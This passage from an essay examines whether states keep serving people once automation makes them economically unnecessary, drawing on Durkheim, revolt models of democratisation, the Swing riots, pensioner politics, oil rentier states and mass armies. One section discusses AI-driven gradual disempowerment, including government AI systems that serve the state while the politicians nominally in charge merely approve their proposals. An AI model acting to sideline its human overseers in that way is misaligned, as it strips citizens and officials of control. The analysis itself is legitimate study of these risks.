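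In *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960), Gouldner argued that a powerful party may be able to take benefits without returning them, so usefulness alone can't explain why people repay one another. He thought part of the explanation was a widely shared moral rule that people should help those who have helped them, and should not injure them. This comes close to the premise Durkheim needs, since it gives the stronger side a reason to repay the weaker. But it ties the duty to benefits received. Gouldner noted that the rule can't fully apply to children, old people or people with severe disabilities, and that societies need other moral rules to protect them. People replaced by machines could claim repayment for past work, as retired people can now, but their grandchildren might never have worked and would need some other rule to protect them.

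Slavery is an awkward case for Durkheim, because plantation owners depended on enslaved people for generations without coming to feel that they owed them equal rights. He would class slavery as a forced division of labor, and therefore abnormal. That fits his theory, but it also shows how hard the theory is to refute, since any case in which dependence fails to create moral ties can be classed as abnormal. Durkheim admits that no society has a division of labor completely free of force. A more testable version of the theory is that moral ties are stronger where dependence is mutual, continuous and fairly equal. If that is right, automation would be a problem long before people became completely dispensable, because it would first make dependence unequal.

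### Problems with the evidence from law

Durkheim's claim that work has become the main source of cohesion relies on comparing the amounts of two kinds of law, and critics have found serious faults with this measure. Merton (1994), in *Durkheim's Division of Labor in Society*, a review first published in 1934, explains that a good measure would require law to change in step with solidarity, so that if restitutive law grew more in one period than in the next, organic solidarity must have done so too. Durkheim never shows this, and it is hard to see how he could have, since he turned to law because he had no direct way to measure solidarity.

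The ties between people also don't always show up in law. Merton notes that for much of the Middle Ages, custom regulated cooperation between people with different functions without becoming civil law. In modern societies, a sense of honor restrains people and binds them together, but it isn't reflected in repressive law. Durkheim was also wrong to think that the simplest societies had only penal law. Later fieldwork, including Bronisław Malinowski's, found that they had civil obligations between individuals, which people regularly enforced.

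Richard Schwartz and James Miller tested the historical claim more broadly in *Legal Evolution and Societal Complexity* (1964), which compared 51 societies. They found police forces only in societies with a substantial division of labor. Mediation and the payment of damages, which Durkheim would have expected to come with specialization, existed in many societies with hardly any specialization. These findings are nearly the opposite of what he predicted. But the study tested only his history of law, and specialized societies could still owe much of their cohesion to mutual dependence.

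The measure's failure matters most for judging how important work is as a source of moral ties. Dependence may create some of these ties, as the argument about contracts suggests, but Durkheim has no sound evidence that it creates most of them. His theory therefore supports the weak form of the claim about being needed much better than the strong form.

Merton also argues that Durkheim underrated likeness in modern life. Countries at war hold together largely by appealing to common feelings, whatever jobs their citizens do. Even Durkheim's reply to Spencer relies on shared values, because a society has to decide which contracts are just before it enforces them. If the rules of cooperation draw some of their force from values people already share, those values might still protect people who no longer cooperate in production.

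### What the theory predicts if most roles disappear

Durkheim didn't consider a society in which most people had no productive role, and his theory allows at least three predictions about one.

The most direct prediction from Durkheim's view is that moral ties would weaken if people were no longer needed for work, as they do in an organization whose members have too little to do. The ties might also weaken unevenly. Durkheim thinks individuals feel duties to society because it provides everything they need, and society feels duties to individuals because it needs their cooperation. People living on a state income would depend on society more than ever, while society would depend on them less, so they might stay loyal to institutions that no longer felt obliged to them. If the prediction is right, people without work should lose standing and connection even where their incomes are secure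 and the rules about what they receive are clear.

A second possibility is that societies would again hold together by likeness, which Durkheim calls mechanical solidarity. He says it never disappears completely, but he doubts that it could hold a modern society together by itself, because people have less and less in common. The outcome would depend heavily on which beliefs they shared. Durkheim thought one belief was still gaining strength, that every individual has dignity, and a society that took it seriously would have a reason to look after people who did no work. Cohesion based on nation or religion might protect only those who conformed. By Durkheim's account, societies that rely on mechanical solidarity harshly punish people who offend common beliefs, and they can lose members without much trouble. Growing support for punishing nonconformity would be a sign of this outcome.

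New functions might also replace the old ones. Durkheim's division of labor is much wider than paid employment and includes the roles of family members, judges, scientists and officials. He also explains specialization as a response to competition. As more people crowd together, they avoid destroying each other by finding different things to do. People pushed out of production by machines might similarly find new ways to be useful, including unpaid ones.

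But the explanation doesn't guarantee a place for everyone, particularly if machines can compete for the new roles too. Inventing positions wouldn't be enough, as the imperial court showed, because a function binds people only if others need it often. Caring every day for a neighbor who has no other help meets that condition, while drawing a salary for writing reports that nobody reads does not.

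## The case that votes, law and the threat of revolt matter more

People may also have influence that doesn't depend on anyone needing them. A crowd can burn a farmer's barn whether or not the farmer needs its help with the harvest, and a retired person's vote counts as much as a worker's. If institutions respond to people mostly because of threats and rights like these, automation will do much less harm than the strong form of the claim predicts.

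### Why elites gave away the vote

During the nineteenth century, most Western countries extended the vote to poorer people, and higher taxes on the rich followed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Their model has a rich elite, which begins with all the political power, and a poor majority, which always wins if it revolts. Revolt destroys part of the economy, the poor share what is left, and the elite get nothing.

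Let s be the elite's share of income and d the share that a revolt would destroy. The poor receive 1 − s if they stay quiet and 1 − d if they revolt, so revolt pays when s is greater than d. Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year and the elite take 60 of them. If a revolt would destroy 40% of income, the poor could raise their income from 40 to 60 by revolting. If it would destroy 80%, their income would fall to 20.

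This condition does not include the elite's need for the poor's work. Automation could even make revolt more attractive. If it raised the elite's share of income to 95%, the poor would gain from any revolt that destroyed less than 95% of income. They might also be able to seize more. Acemoglu and Robinson note that human capital, such as people's skills, is harder to take over than some other assets, and automation would move wealth from skills to machines.

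An elite facing revolt could tax itself and pay the money to the poor. But the poor can rarely stay organized for long, and they know in advance that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because they can then set taxes themselves even in years when they couldn't revolt.

We can work out when the elite have to give the poor the vote by adding a few assumptions. Revolt again destroys 40% of income. The poor are 90% of the population, and the state pays everyone an equal transfer. The highest workable tax rate is 50%, because above that people would move their production out of the taxed economy. At that rate the poor pay 20 in tax and receive 45 in transfers, so their income rises from 40 to 65. They value next year's income at 90% of this year's. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the poor as an average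 yearly income, with later years counting for less.

| How often the poor could revolt | Transfers only in years when they could revolt | Revolution | The vote | What the elite do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 4 | 48 | 60 | 65 | Extend the vote |
| 1 year in 2 | 54 | 60 | 65 | Extend the vote |
| 9 years in 10 | 63 | 60 | 65 | Pay transfers and keep power |

With these numbers, transfers can prevent revolution only if the poor could revolt in at least 78% of years. A constant threat of revolt makes the elite's promises believable, so a poor population that is always ready to revolt is less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state while an oligarchy kept control, whereas Britain and France extended the vote.

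British history fits the model fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s the House of Commons saw no need for further reform and resisted several attempts at it. It passed a second Reform Act in 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. On this account, people won votes mainly because the elite feared them, rather than because rulers needed their work, taxes or military service. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed, especially to votes for women.

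The model's assumption that the elite can't take back the vote matters a great deal for people whom nobody needs. Acemoglu and Robinson defend it by arguing that excluding people becomes harder once they have formed political parties. But they also describe France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. New restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup in 1851. Legal rights didn't protect those men for long, and neither did being needed, since French employers and the army presumably needed them as much in 1850 as in 1848.

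### The Swing riots

In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began a wave of riots that spread to 45 counties. They burned haystacks and farmhouses, extorted money and food, and smashed threshing machines. Many of their victims received threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", an imaginary avenger. The Swing riots are valuable evidence because machines were taking the rioters' work.

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Laborers had done it by hand, and it provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tests whether the machines caused unrest, using newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate them across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

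That difference alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots, since farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to test the link. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and English farmers preferred to grow it on light soils. Parishes with light soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but had no more unrest than other parishes in earlier decades. Using only the differences in machine ownership that soil predicts, they estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in a simple comparison. They attribute the gap partly to poor records, because only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertisements mentioning one. The number of riots each machine caused is thus much less certain than the finding that machines caused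 riots.

The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where laborers could more easily find other work. This fits Schoppa's argument that people who can't escape a problem have more reason to fight it together. If machines could do most jobs, workers would have little other work to turn to.

The riots also affected national politics. At most 3% of the English population could vote in 1830, and most constituencies were small market towns surrounded by farmland. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved Grey's reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Grey then asked the king to call an election, which became a referendum on reform, with the Whigs in favor and the Tories against.

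Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. After allowing for earlier election results and local conditions, they found that each additional riot raised the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect. The riots also didn't predict the result of the 1830 election, most of which came before them, so the affected places probably weren't already turning toward reform. Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect by comparing similar constituencies and by using each constituency's travel time from the village where the riots began, because the unrest spread along the roads. These methods gave estimates two to five times as large.

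The reformers' average share of seats rose from 42.9% in the 1830 national election to 56.6% in 1831. The rioters were laborers who had no vote and whose winter work was disappearing. By the main estimate, their riots alone would have raised the share to 48.1%, which is nearly two-fifths of the increase, although Aidt and Franck describe it as about half.

Farm laborers still couldn't vote after the Reform Act of 1832. The act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters were householders and tenants with enough property to qualify. Existing voters who feared an uprising had reason to win over the middle class so that radical leaders couldn't unite it with the poor. The state also had reason to want the new voters' money and businesses, so the reform fits both the theory about revolution and Clark and colleagues' theory about credible exits.

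The laborers were also still needed to some extent. Caprettini and Voth found that threshing machines raised unemployment in winter but not in summer, when farmers presumably still needed help with the harvest. The rioters had lost only some of their work, and people who lose all of it may not be able to do what they did.

A later paper further weakens the case that violence mattered. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck examined how members of Parliament voted in March 1831. Rural riots made no difference to their votes. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful public agitation had more, and without these pressures the bill would probably have lost. The two findings are compatible, because most members didn't live in the places they represented, while the voters who went to the polls that spring did. But the later paper also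 suggests that people could influence Parliament without withholding labor or using violence. Politicians may have listened to petitions because they cared about public opinion, or because peaceful crowds showed them how many people might turn violent.

Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also prompted democratic reform outside Britain, in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

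### When soldiers refuse to shoot

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolt always succeeds, but the Swing riots failed as an uprising. Army units put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

If the revolt in the earlier example could fail, the poor would still get 60 from success but nothing from failure. If they currently receive 40, they should revolt only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. If they receive 5 and the elite take 95, any chance above one in twelve is enough. So people with little to lose may revolt even when they will probably fail, but no degree of inequality makes revolt worthwhile if it is certain to fail.

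Those odds have depended heavily on soldiers. In Petrograd in 1917, troops ordered to fire on demonstrators mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. In Beijing in 1989, enough troops obeyed orders to crush the protests around Tiananmen Square, and the government survived. Germany had Europe's largest left-wing party before the First World War, but its oligarchy kept control until 1918, when the army collapsed and sailors and soldiers mutinied, and democracy followed in 1919.

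The threat of revolt depends partly on rulers needing soldiers, even where they no longer need workers. Automated police and armies could end their need for soldiers.

A revolt that soldiers can crush may still win something, as the Swing riots did by frightening voters. But those voters had just seen a revolution in France and feared worse would follow in England. Riots would frighten an elite much less if it knew they could never grow into a revolution.

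### Pensioners

People who already have the vote may be able to influence governments without threatening anyone. Retired people are the largest group in modern democracies who have influence without working. Vlandas (2023), in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia*, argues that governments increasingly put their interests ahead of workers'. Most live on state pensions or on income from savings and property. In Europe they are more likely than younger people to vote and to belong to a political party, and in the United States they are also a larger source of campaign donations.

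Leaving work changes what pensioners want from a government. Vlandas and Abel Bojar studied 65 elections in more than 25 countries and found that pensioners were less likely to support a government after high inflation, which reduces the value of savings, but not after high unemployment. Britain's economy has grown slowly over the past two decades, but its governments have largely protected pensions through the "triple lock", which raises the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation or 2.5%. At the 2019 election, nearly 70% of voters over 70 chose the governing Conservatives, while 56% of those aged 18 to 24 chose Labour.

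This fits poorly with the view that states invest in people because they need their work. If that view were right, a government short of money should protect schools, which train future workers, before pensions. But research reviewed by Vlandas finds that American states and school districts spend less on education where more residents are old, and that wealthy countries which spend more on the old have less left for childcare and schools. Total spending on pensions is weaker evidence, because it rises with the number of pensioners even if each of them gets no more. The choice between pensions and schools is better evidence because pensioners have finished working, while students will soon start.

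Pensions can also help recipients defend them politically. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argued that Social Security, the American public pension, helped make older people one of the country's most politically active groups. It gave them a secure income, the freedom to retire and a benefit worth protecting. Richer people are usually more active in politics, but Campbell found that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to take political action over Social Security, because they depended on it more. A state income for people replaced by machines might create a similar group of voters, if it began while their votes still counted.

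A defender of the strong form can still argue that pensioners have ties to people who work, that other voters may think pensioners earned their pensions, and that many pensioners own homes or shares.

Property is probably the least important of these. Older people in Britain favor higher pensions whether they own or rent their homes, although the effect is stronger among owners, according to research Vlandas cites. The poorer pensioners who were most active over Social Security are also unlikely to have owned much.

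Ties to people who work are harder to dismiss, but they can be poor protection for people without political rights. The Nazi regime murdered people with disabilities and mental illnesses, whom it regarded as a burden on the state. Protests by relatives and clergy helped persuade Hitler to order an official halt in August 1941, but medical staff kept killing patients by less visible means. The victims' relatives included workers and soldiers the regime badly needed, but this did not save most of the victims.

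If machines did nearly all the work for a generation, most voters would be like pensioners who had never paid in and had no working relatives. The owners of the machines would pay for them and, unlike today's workers, would not expect to need the same payments later. But these voters would be nearly everyone, while pensioners today are a minority. Pensioners' experience is good evidence that votes can protect people who don't work when others do, but it doesn't show whether votes could make a few owners support everyone else.

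### Capital, taxes and legal control

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together as AI replaces them. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, disputes this in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages would disappear but points out that people would still own capital. All income would go to the owners of capital if AI systems earned nothing for themselves. If they did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can build more computers quickly. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

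Davidson makes a similar point about the state. People who hold office would still have legal control over it, and truthful AI advisers could warn them before they lost that control. All this assumes that AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what the people in charge of them want. If they are, Davidson thinks the more likely danger is that a few people end up with most of the power. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

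This is a strong reply to the prediction that all humans will lose power, but it is less reassuring for ordinary people. Only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on, and Davidson agrees that states may lose their incentive to serve citizens whose labor has no value. To spread ownership more widely, Davidson suggests that the state tax AI, give everyone a share of the money, and legally require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision every year.

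The main objection in a reply apparently written by Kulveit is that property and taxation both rely on state enforcement, so people without wages would depend more on the state. Davidson asked why that would be a change, since property already depends entirely on the state. Another commenter answered that wages limit the damage from losing property. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Relying on the same legal right is therefore riskier for someone without a job to fall back on.

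The reply also questions whether legal control would still mean real control. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say over the money. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side fought and executed Charles I, its successors overthrew James II, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. After that, British kings had good reason to give way. If so, the example fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because kings gave up power to people who could threaten them. It should still worry voters who could no longer threaten anyone, since a legal right can outlast its holders' ability to enforce it.

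Much of the disagreement is about whom a government's AI systems would serve. Kulveit expects them to serve the state as an institution, with the politicians nominally in charge merely approving what the systems proposed. If the systems instead served one person, such as a president, the result would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson doubts that politicians would let themselves be sidelined in this way, because they could foresee it and change the systems' goals. But keeping politicians in control of AI would do little for citizens who had lost their own power over those politicians.

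### A personal AI for everyone

Citizens might keep up if each had an AI system that faithfully represented their interests. Kulveit and colleagues recommended developing such representatives, but Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that they wouldn't be enough. Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could pay for much more powerful ones.

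Rich organizations can already hire better lawyers than most people can. But people currently do an organization's thinking, so someone who challenges a large company faces, at most, the cleverest people who work there. Kulveit expects the gap between a cheap AI system and the best one a company can buy to be much wider than the gap between people. Large organizations also lose information and decide slowly because they have to divide their thinking among many people, and AI would remove some of these weaknesses.

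Giving everyone equally capable systems wouldn't fully solve the problem. A company's AI systems could share information and follow one plan, while millions of personal representatives would be pursuing different people's goals and might struggle to act together. People would have the same trouble organizing that workers had, but without the option of a strike. Some commenters argued that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. There is little evidence either way. Kulveit's research group began experiments in which AI systems bargained with one another, but cut them back almost to nothing for lack of funding.

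Kulveit thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". One commenter proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative and have them all debate under fixed rules, like a parliament. A government probably wouldn't set up or obey such a body unless it already answered to its citizens, so the proposal would have to pass while votes and courts still worked.

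## Evidence from taxes, oil and armies

No government can yet do without its people, but some need much less from them than others. A ruler with enough oil can pay officials and soldiers without taxing anyone. If governments respond to people because they need them, such a ruler should be less responsive than one who depends on taxes. A government should also become more responsive when it starts taxing people or drafting them into its army.

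### Oil and democracy

Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea of the rentier state in a 1970 essay on Iran, whose government received large payments from abroad for oil, an industry with little connection to the rest of the economy. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy thought such payments made governments independent of their citizens. These governments could grow without raising taxes, and could use the money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers shortened the argument to "no representation without taxation".

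Oil reduces what a government needs from its people and gives the government more money to spend on staying in power. Either effect could explain the evidence that oil states are less democratic, and income from AI would probably have both.

Michael Ross published the best-known statistical study of the question in 2001. In his 2015 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, he concludes that oil makes autocracies last longer, and notes that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and also found that countries with more oil were less democratic, although the relationship varied a good deal between regions.

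Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without it. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to hold democracy back. Of 53 states that relied on natural resources, they judged that only eight might have suffered politically.

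In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before 1980. Most of the data come from times and places with hardly any oil. No country produced even $100 worth per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often, or five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 worth per person count as oil producers. Andersen and Ross add that Haber and Menaldo did not compare the 53 states with others. Those states had become somewhat more democratic, but countries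 without oil had changed much more.

The timing supports Mahdavy's explanation, because oil seems to have started protecting autocrats only when the money began to reach them. It isn't conclusive, since democracy was also spreading through much of the world after 1980 and may have missed the Middle East for other reasons.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested the idea in reverse by following 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. Some would have done so anyway, but after 15 years the gain relative to the general trend among these countries was about 9 points on a 100-point democracy scale, and about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell by roughly 10% of GDP in the ten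 years after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Compared with countries that had no oil, however, those that peaked after 1980 mostly just stopped falling further behind on democracy.

Results also depend on how researchers measure oil. Many studies have used oil exports as a share of GDP, but Ross points out that a poor country can score highly on this measure because its people can't afford to use much oil. Production per person avoids that problem, but it can still be affected by how a country is governed. Autocracies seem to drill less than democracies because oil companies avoid badly governed countries, which should make oil look less harmful to democracy than it is.

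Smith and Waldner are more skeptical that oil harms democracy. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, Middle Eastern ones have stayed autocratic, and those in Africa and Southeast Asia have varied. Smith and Waldner argue that the harmful effect is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of these are tiny states that appear in the data only because they survived as separate countries, and when Smith and Waldner correct for this, the effect disappears. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

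Oil revenue has probably helped some autocracies survive since about 1980. This supports the weak form of the claim that being needed keeps institutions responsive. It gives little support to the strong form, under which large oil revenues should damage democracies too.

### Taxes and windfalls within one country

Experiments on taxation come closer to separating a government's need for people's money from the other effects of oil. In 2015, the Democratic Republic of Congo split up its provinces, and Kasaï Central lost a diamond-rich territory and about 40% of its revenue. Its governor turned to a property tax that almost nobody in the provincial capital, Kananga, had ever paid. The government randomly chose which neighborhoods its collectors would visit first. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* uses this to compare neighborhoods with and without the tax campaign, 356 in all.

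Collectors went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the house and asked for payment. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for a typical household. In the other neighborhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, which hardly anyone did. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also made people about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit a written evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time.

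Paying the tax doesn't seem to have prompted people to take part. Within the taxed neighborhoods, people who had paid were no more active than people who hadn't, but people the collectors had registered were more active than people they had missed. Weigel thinks the best explanation is bargaining. One resident complained at a meeting that the government did nothing about the erosion threatening the neighborhood, "so why should we pay?" This fits the exit game, in which people have leverage when a government wants something they can withhold. But some of those who took part had already paid and had nothing left to withhold that year. The campaign may also have persuaded residents that the government was capable enough to be worth talking to.

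The experiment shows that taxation made citizens demand more, but not that officials gave them more. Residents had little power to insist, because the provincial government was autocratic and there were no elections in 2016 or 2017. The effect might also fade as people get used to the tax. A summary by the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) warns that a first attempt at collection can't show how people would react to later ones.

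In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler describes an experiment in an Indonesian district that was expecting money from a new oil field. The experiment led some residents to think of the district's budget as their taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and to take political action against the district's leaders. But information about how the government spent its money also made people in the windfall group more willing to act, so publishing clear accounts could replace some of the pressure that taxes create. Like Weigel's experiment, this one measured what citizens did but not how officials responded.

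In Brazil, towns elect their mayors but get much of their money from the federal government. The amount jumps when a town's population passes certain thresholds, so two towns of almost the same size can receive very different sums. Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini and colleagues compared such towns in *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), using federal audits to measure corruption. Larger transfers increased corruption and led to less educated candidates for mayor, yet mayors became more likely to win reelection.

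In *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (2017), Lucie Gadenne compared such transfers with money towns raised themselves. A federal program helped towns modernize their tax offices. Towns that joined collected more tax and improved their schools' buildings and equipment. Extra transfers, which towns could spend just as freely, produced no measurable improvement in local infrastructure.

The Brazilian findings are among the best evidence for the weak form, because the towns all had elections and the same national courts, yet officials behaved differently depending on where the money came from. Gadenne's comparison is less secure than the one based on population thresholds, because towns chose whether to join the tax program, and mayors who wanted to improve the schools may have been more likely to join. Voters may also know more about taxes than about transfers. If that explains the difference, a government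 that depends on AI revenue might behave better when its citizens can see exactly how much it receives.

Elections didn't make up for the missing pressure from taxpayers, and mayors who received more money found it easier to stay in office. But people in these towns still worked and paid some local tax, so the studies can't show how a mayor would behave if nobody in town did either.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

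Democracy scores measure accountability, but some oil-rich autocrats look after people who cannot remove them. Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc (2023), in *Natural Resources, State Ownership, and Economic Development*, found that countries with more natural resources have lower poverty rates on average, though this could partly be because those countries are richer.

Averages hide large differences between countries. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) reports that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's small circle kept most of the oil money. Neither government needed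 its people's taxes, so need can't easily explain the difference.

Eibl and Hertog think fear explains it. When Oman first earned money from oil in the 1960s, Sultan Said spent very little of it on his people. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defense, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He believed schools would encourage rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

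Rebels had been fighting in Dhofar, in southern Oman, since 1965. By 1968 they were openly Marxist and wanted to take over the whole country. Many had joined because of hunger and the promise of a better life. After a second group attacked the army in northern Oman in 1970, Qaboos overthrew his father, the sultan, with British help. Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil money let Qaboos pay for this and a stronger army at the same time. By 1976 the government had defeated the rebels.

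Oman might be a special case, because British advisers had a lot of influence there. Eibl and Hertog therefore looked for the same pattern worldwide, comparing each country that faced a serious organized threat with a weighted mix of other countries that had been developing similarly. In oil-rich states where a movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrollment was on average 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than it would otherwise have been. There was no such gain in countries without much oil, which had less money to spend, or in those where rebels only wanted a region to break away. The estimate is based on only nine oil-rich countries, and the pattern held only for left-wing movements, perhaps because they were the ones demanding redistribution.

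This is strong evidence against the idea that governments look after people only when they need their work or taxes. It mostly fits the revolt model, but that model predicts an elite will stop paying for welfare once the danger has passed, and Oman's welfare state lasted for decades after the rebellion ended. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programs are hard to withdraw because cutting them would give opponents something to unite around. People living on income from AI might have some of the same protection, provided the government still had reason to fear them.

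Oman's government became more responsive, providing schools and clinics, but Omanis gained no power to replace the sultan. The government also became better armed. Eibl and Hertog find that repression generally increased in countries that faced such threats, including those that spent more on welfare.

### Countries that were democratic before oil

Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. When companies struck oil in the North Sea in 1969, all Norwegian men had been able to vote since 1898 and all women since 1913, and the country had an established civil service and independent courts. The state takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and saves its oil income in a fund it set up by law in 1990. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule of spending only about as much as they expect the fund to earn.

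Norway shows that voters can control an enormous flow of money they didn't earn. But it is a poor test of what happens when a state no longer needs its people, because the Norwegian state never stopped taxing them. Norwegians pay high taxes on their wages and purchases, and the economy outside the oil industry depends on their work. The government would be in serious trouble without their cooperation, however large its fund.

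Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested more generally whether earlier institutions protect a country. They studied 12 developing countries before and after the year oil discoveries peaked, which usually comes long before production. They compared each country with a weighted mix of others that had no such peak but had similar levels of democracy beforehand. Most became less democratic than their comparison group, although the effect on Brazil was temporary. India and Colombia, the only two that had been highly democratic before the peak, showed no significant change.

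Two countries are very few to base a rule on, and neither had a large oil income. In the years before the peak, income from all natural resources was about 2% of GDP in India and 7% in Colombia, compared with 48% in Gabon. Neither government could have functioned without taxes from its people, so the result doesn't show whether strong institutions would survive under a government that could.

Guyana may become a better test, because it had competitive elections before it began producing oil in 2019 and its oil income is very large for its small population. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that oil has not so far transformed the country's politics in the way resource-curse theory predicts.

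Venezuela had oil long before it became a democracy in 1958. Oil money probably helped keep that democracy stable for decades by paying for benefits that the main parties could share out, but it later helped Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantle the democracy. Venezuela and Norway both fit the view that it matters whether democracy or oil comes first. If the same is true of AI, today's democracies start from a better position than most oil states did. But they would face a harder test than Norway if AI replaced their people's work as well as most of their taxes.

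### Mass armies

States have also needed people to fight for them, and that need rose and fell as technology changed. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armed forces of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They argue that governments could field mass armies only once railroads could move and supply them, and that such armies became less useful in the late twentieth century, when missiles and precision weapons could destroy targets from far away.

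Governments taxed the rich most heavily in the period of mass armies. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. For *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage collected tax rates from 20 countries over two centuries. Countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top rates far more than countries that stayed out of it. Extending the vote had little effect on top rates by itself.

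The weak effect of the vote is a problem for the revolt model, in which poor people use the vote to tax the rich. Scheve and Stasavage explain the wartime taxes by an idea of fairness. If the state forces ordinary men to risk their lives while the rich stay at home and profit from selling weapons to the state, the rich should give up some of their wealth. This is closer to Gouldner's rule that people should repay those who have helped them than to a threat by soldiers to stop fighting. This explanation suggests that service can win people concessions without bargaining, but also that those who no longer serve will lose a powerful argument for taxing the rich.

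Soldiers have more leverage in Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni's *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008). An army can force men into uniform, but forcing them to fight well is much harder. In the model, conscripts make an effort only if they expect to be better off when their side wins. As in the revolt model, they may not believe the elite's promise to share its income later unless they also get the vote.

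In the model, an elite is most likely to give up power when the danger from abroad is moderate. If the danger is slight, the elite doesn't need its soldiers enough to offer them anything. If it is very great, the elite will clearly need them again, so the soldiers can trust its promises without having the vote. This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that a constant threat of revolt makes transfers believable. In both models, people gain lasting power when their leverage is strong but temporary. That should encourage anyone who expects AI to make people unnecessary, since it implies that the best time to win firm rights is while the leverage lasts.

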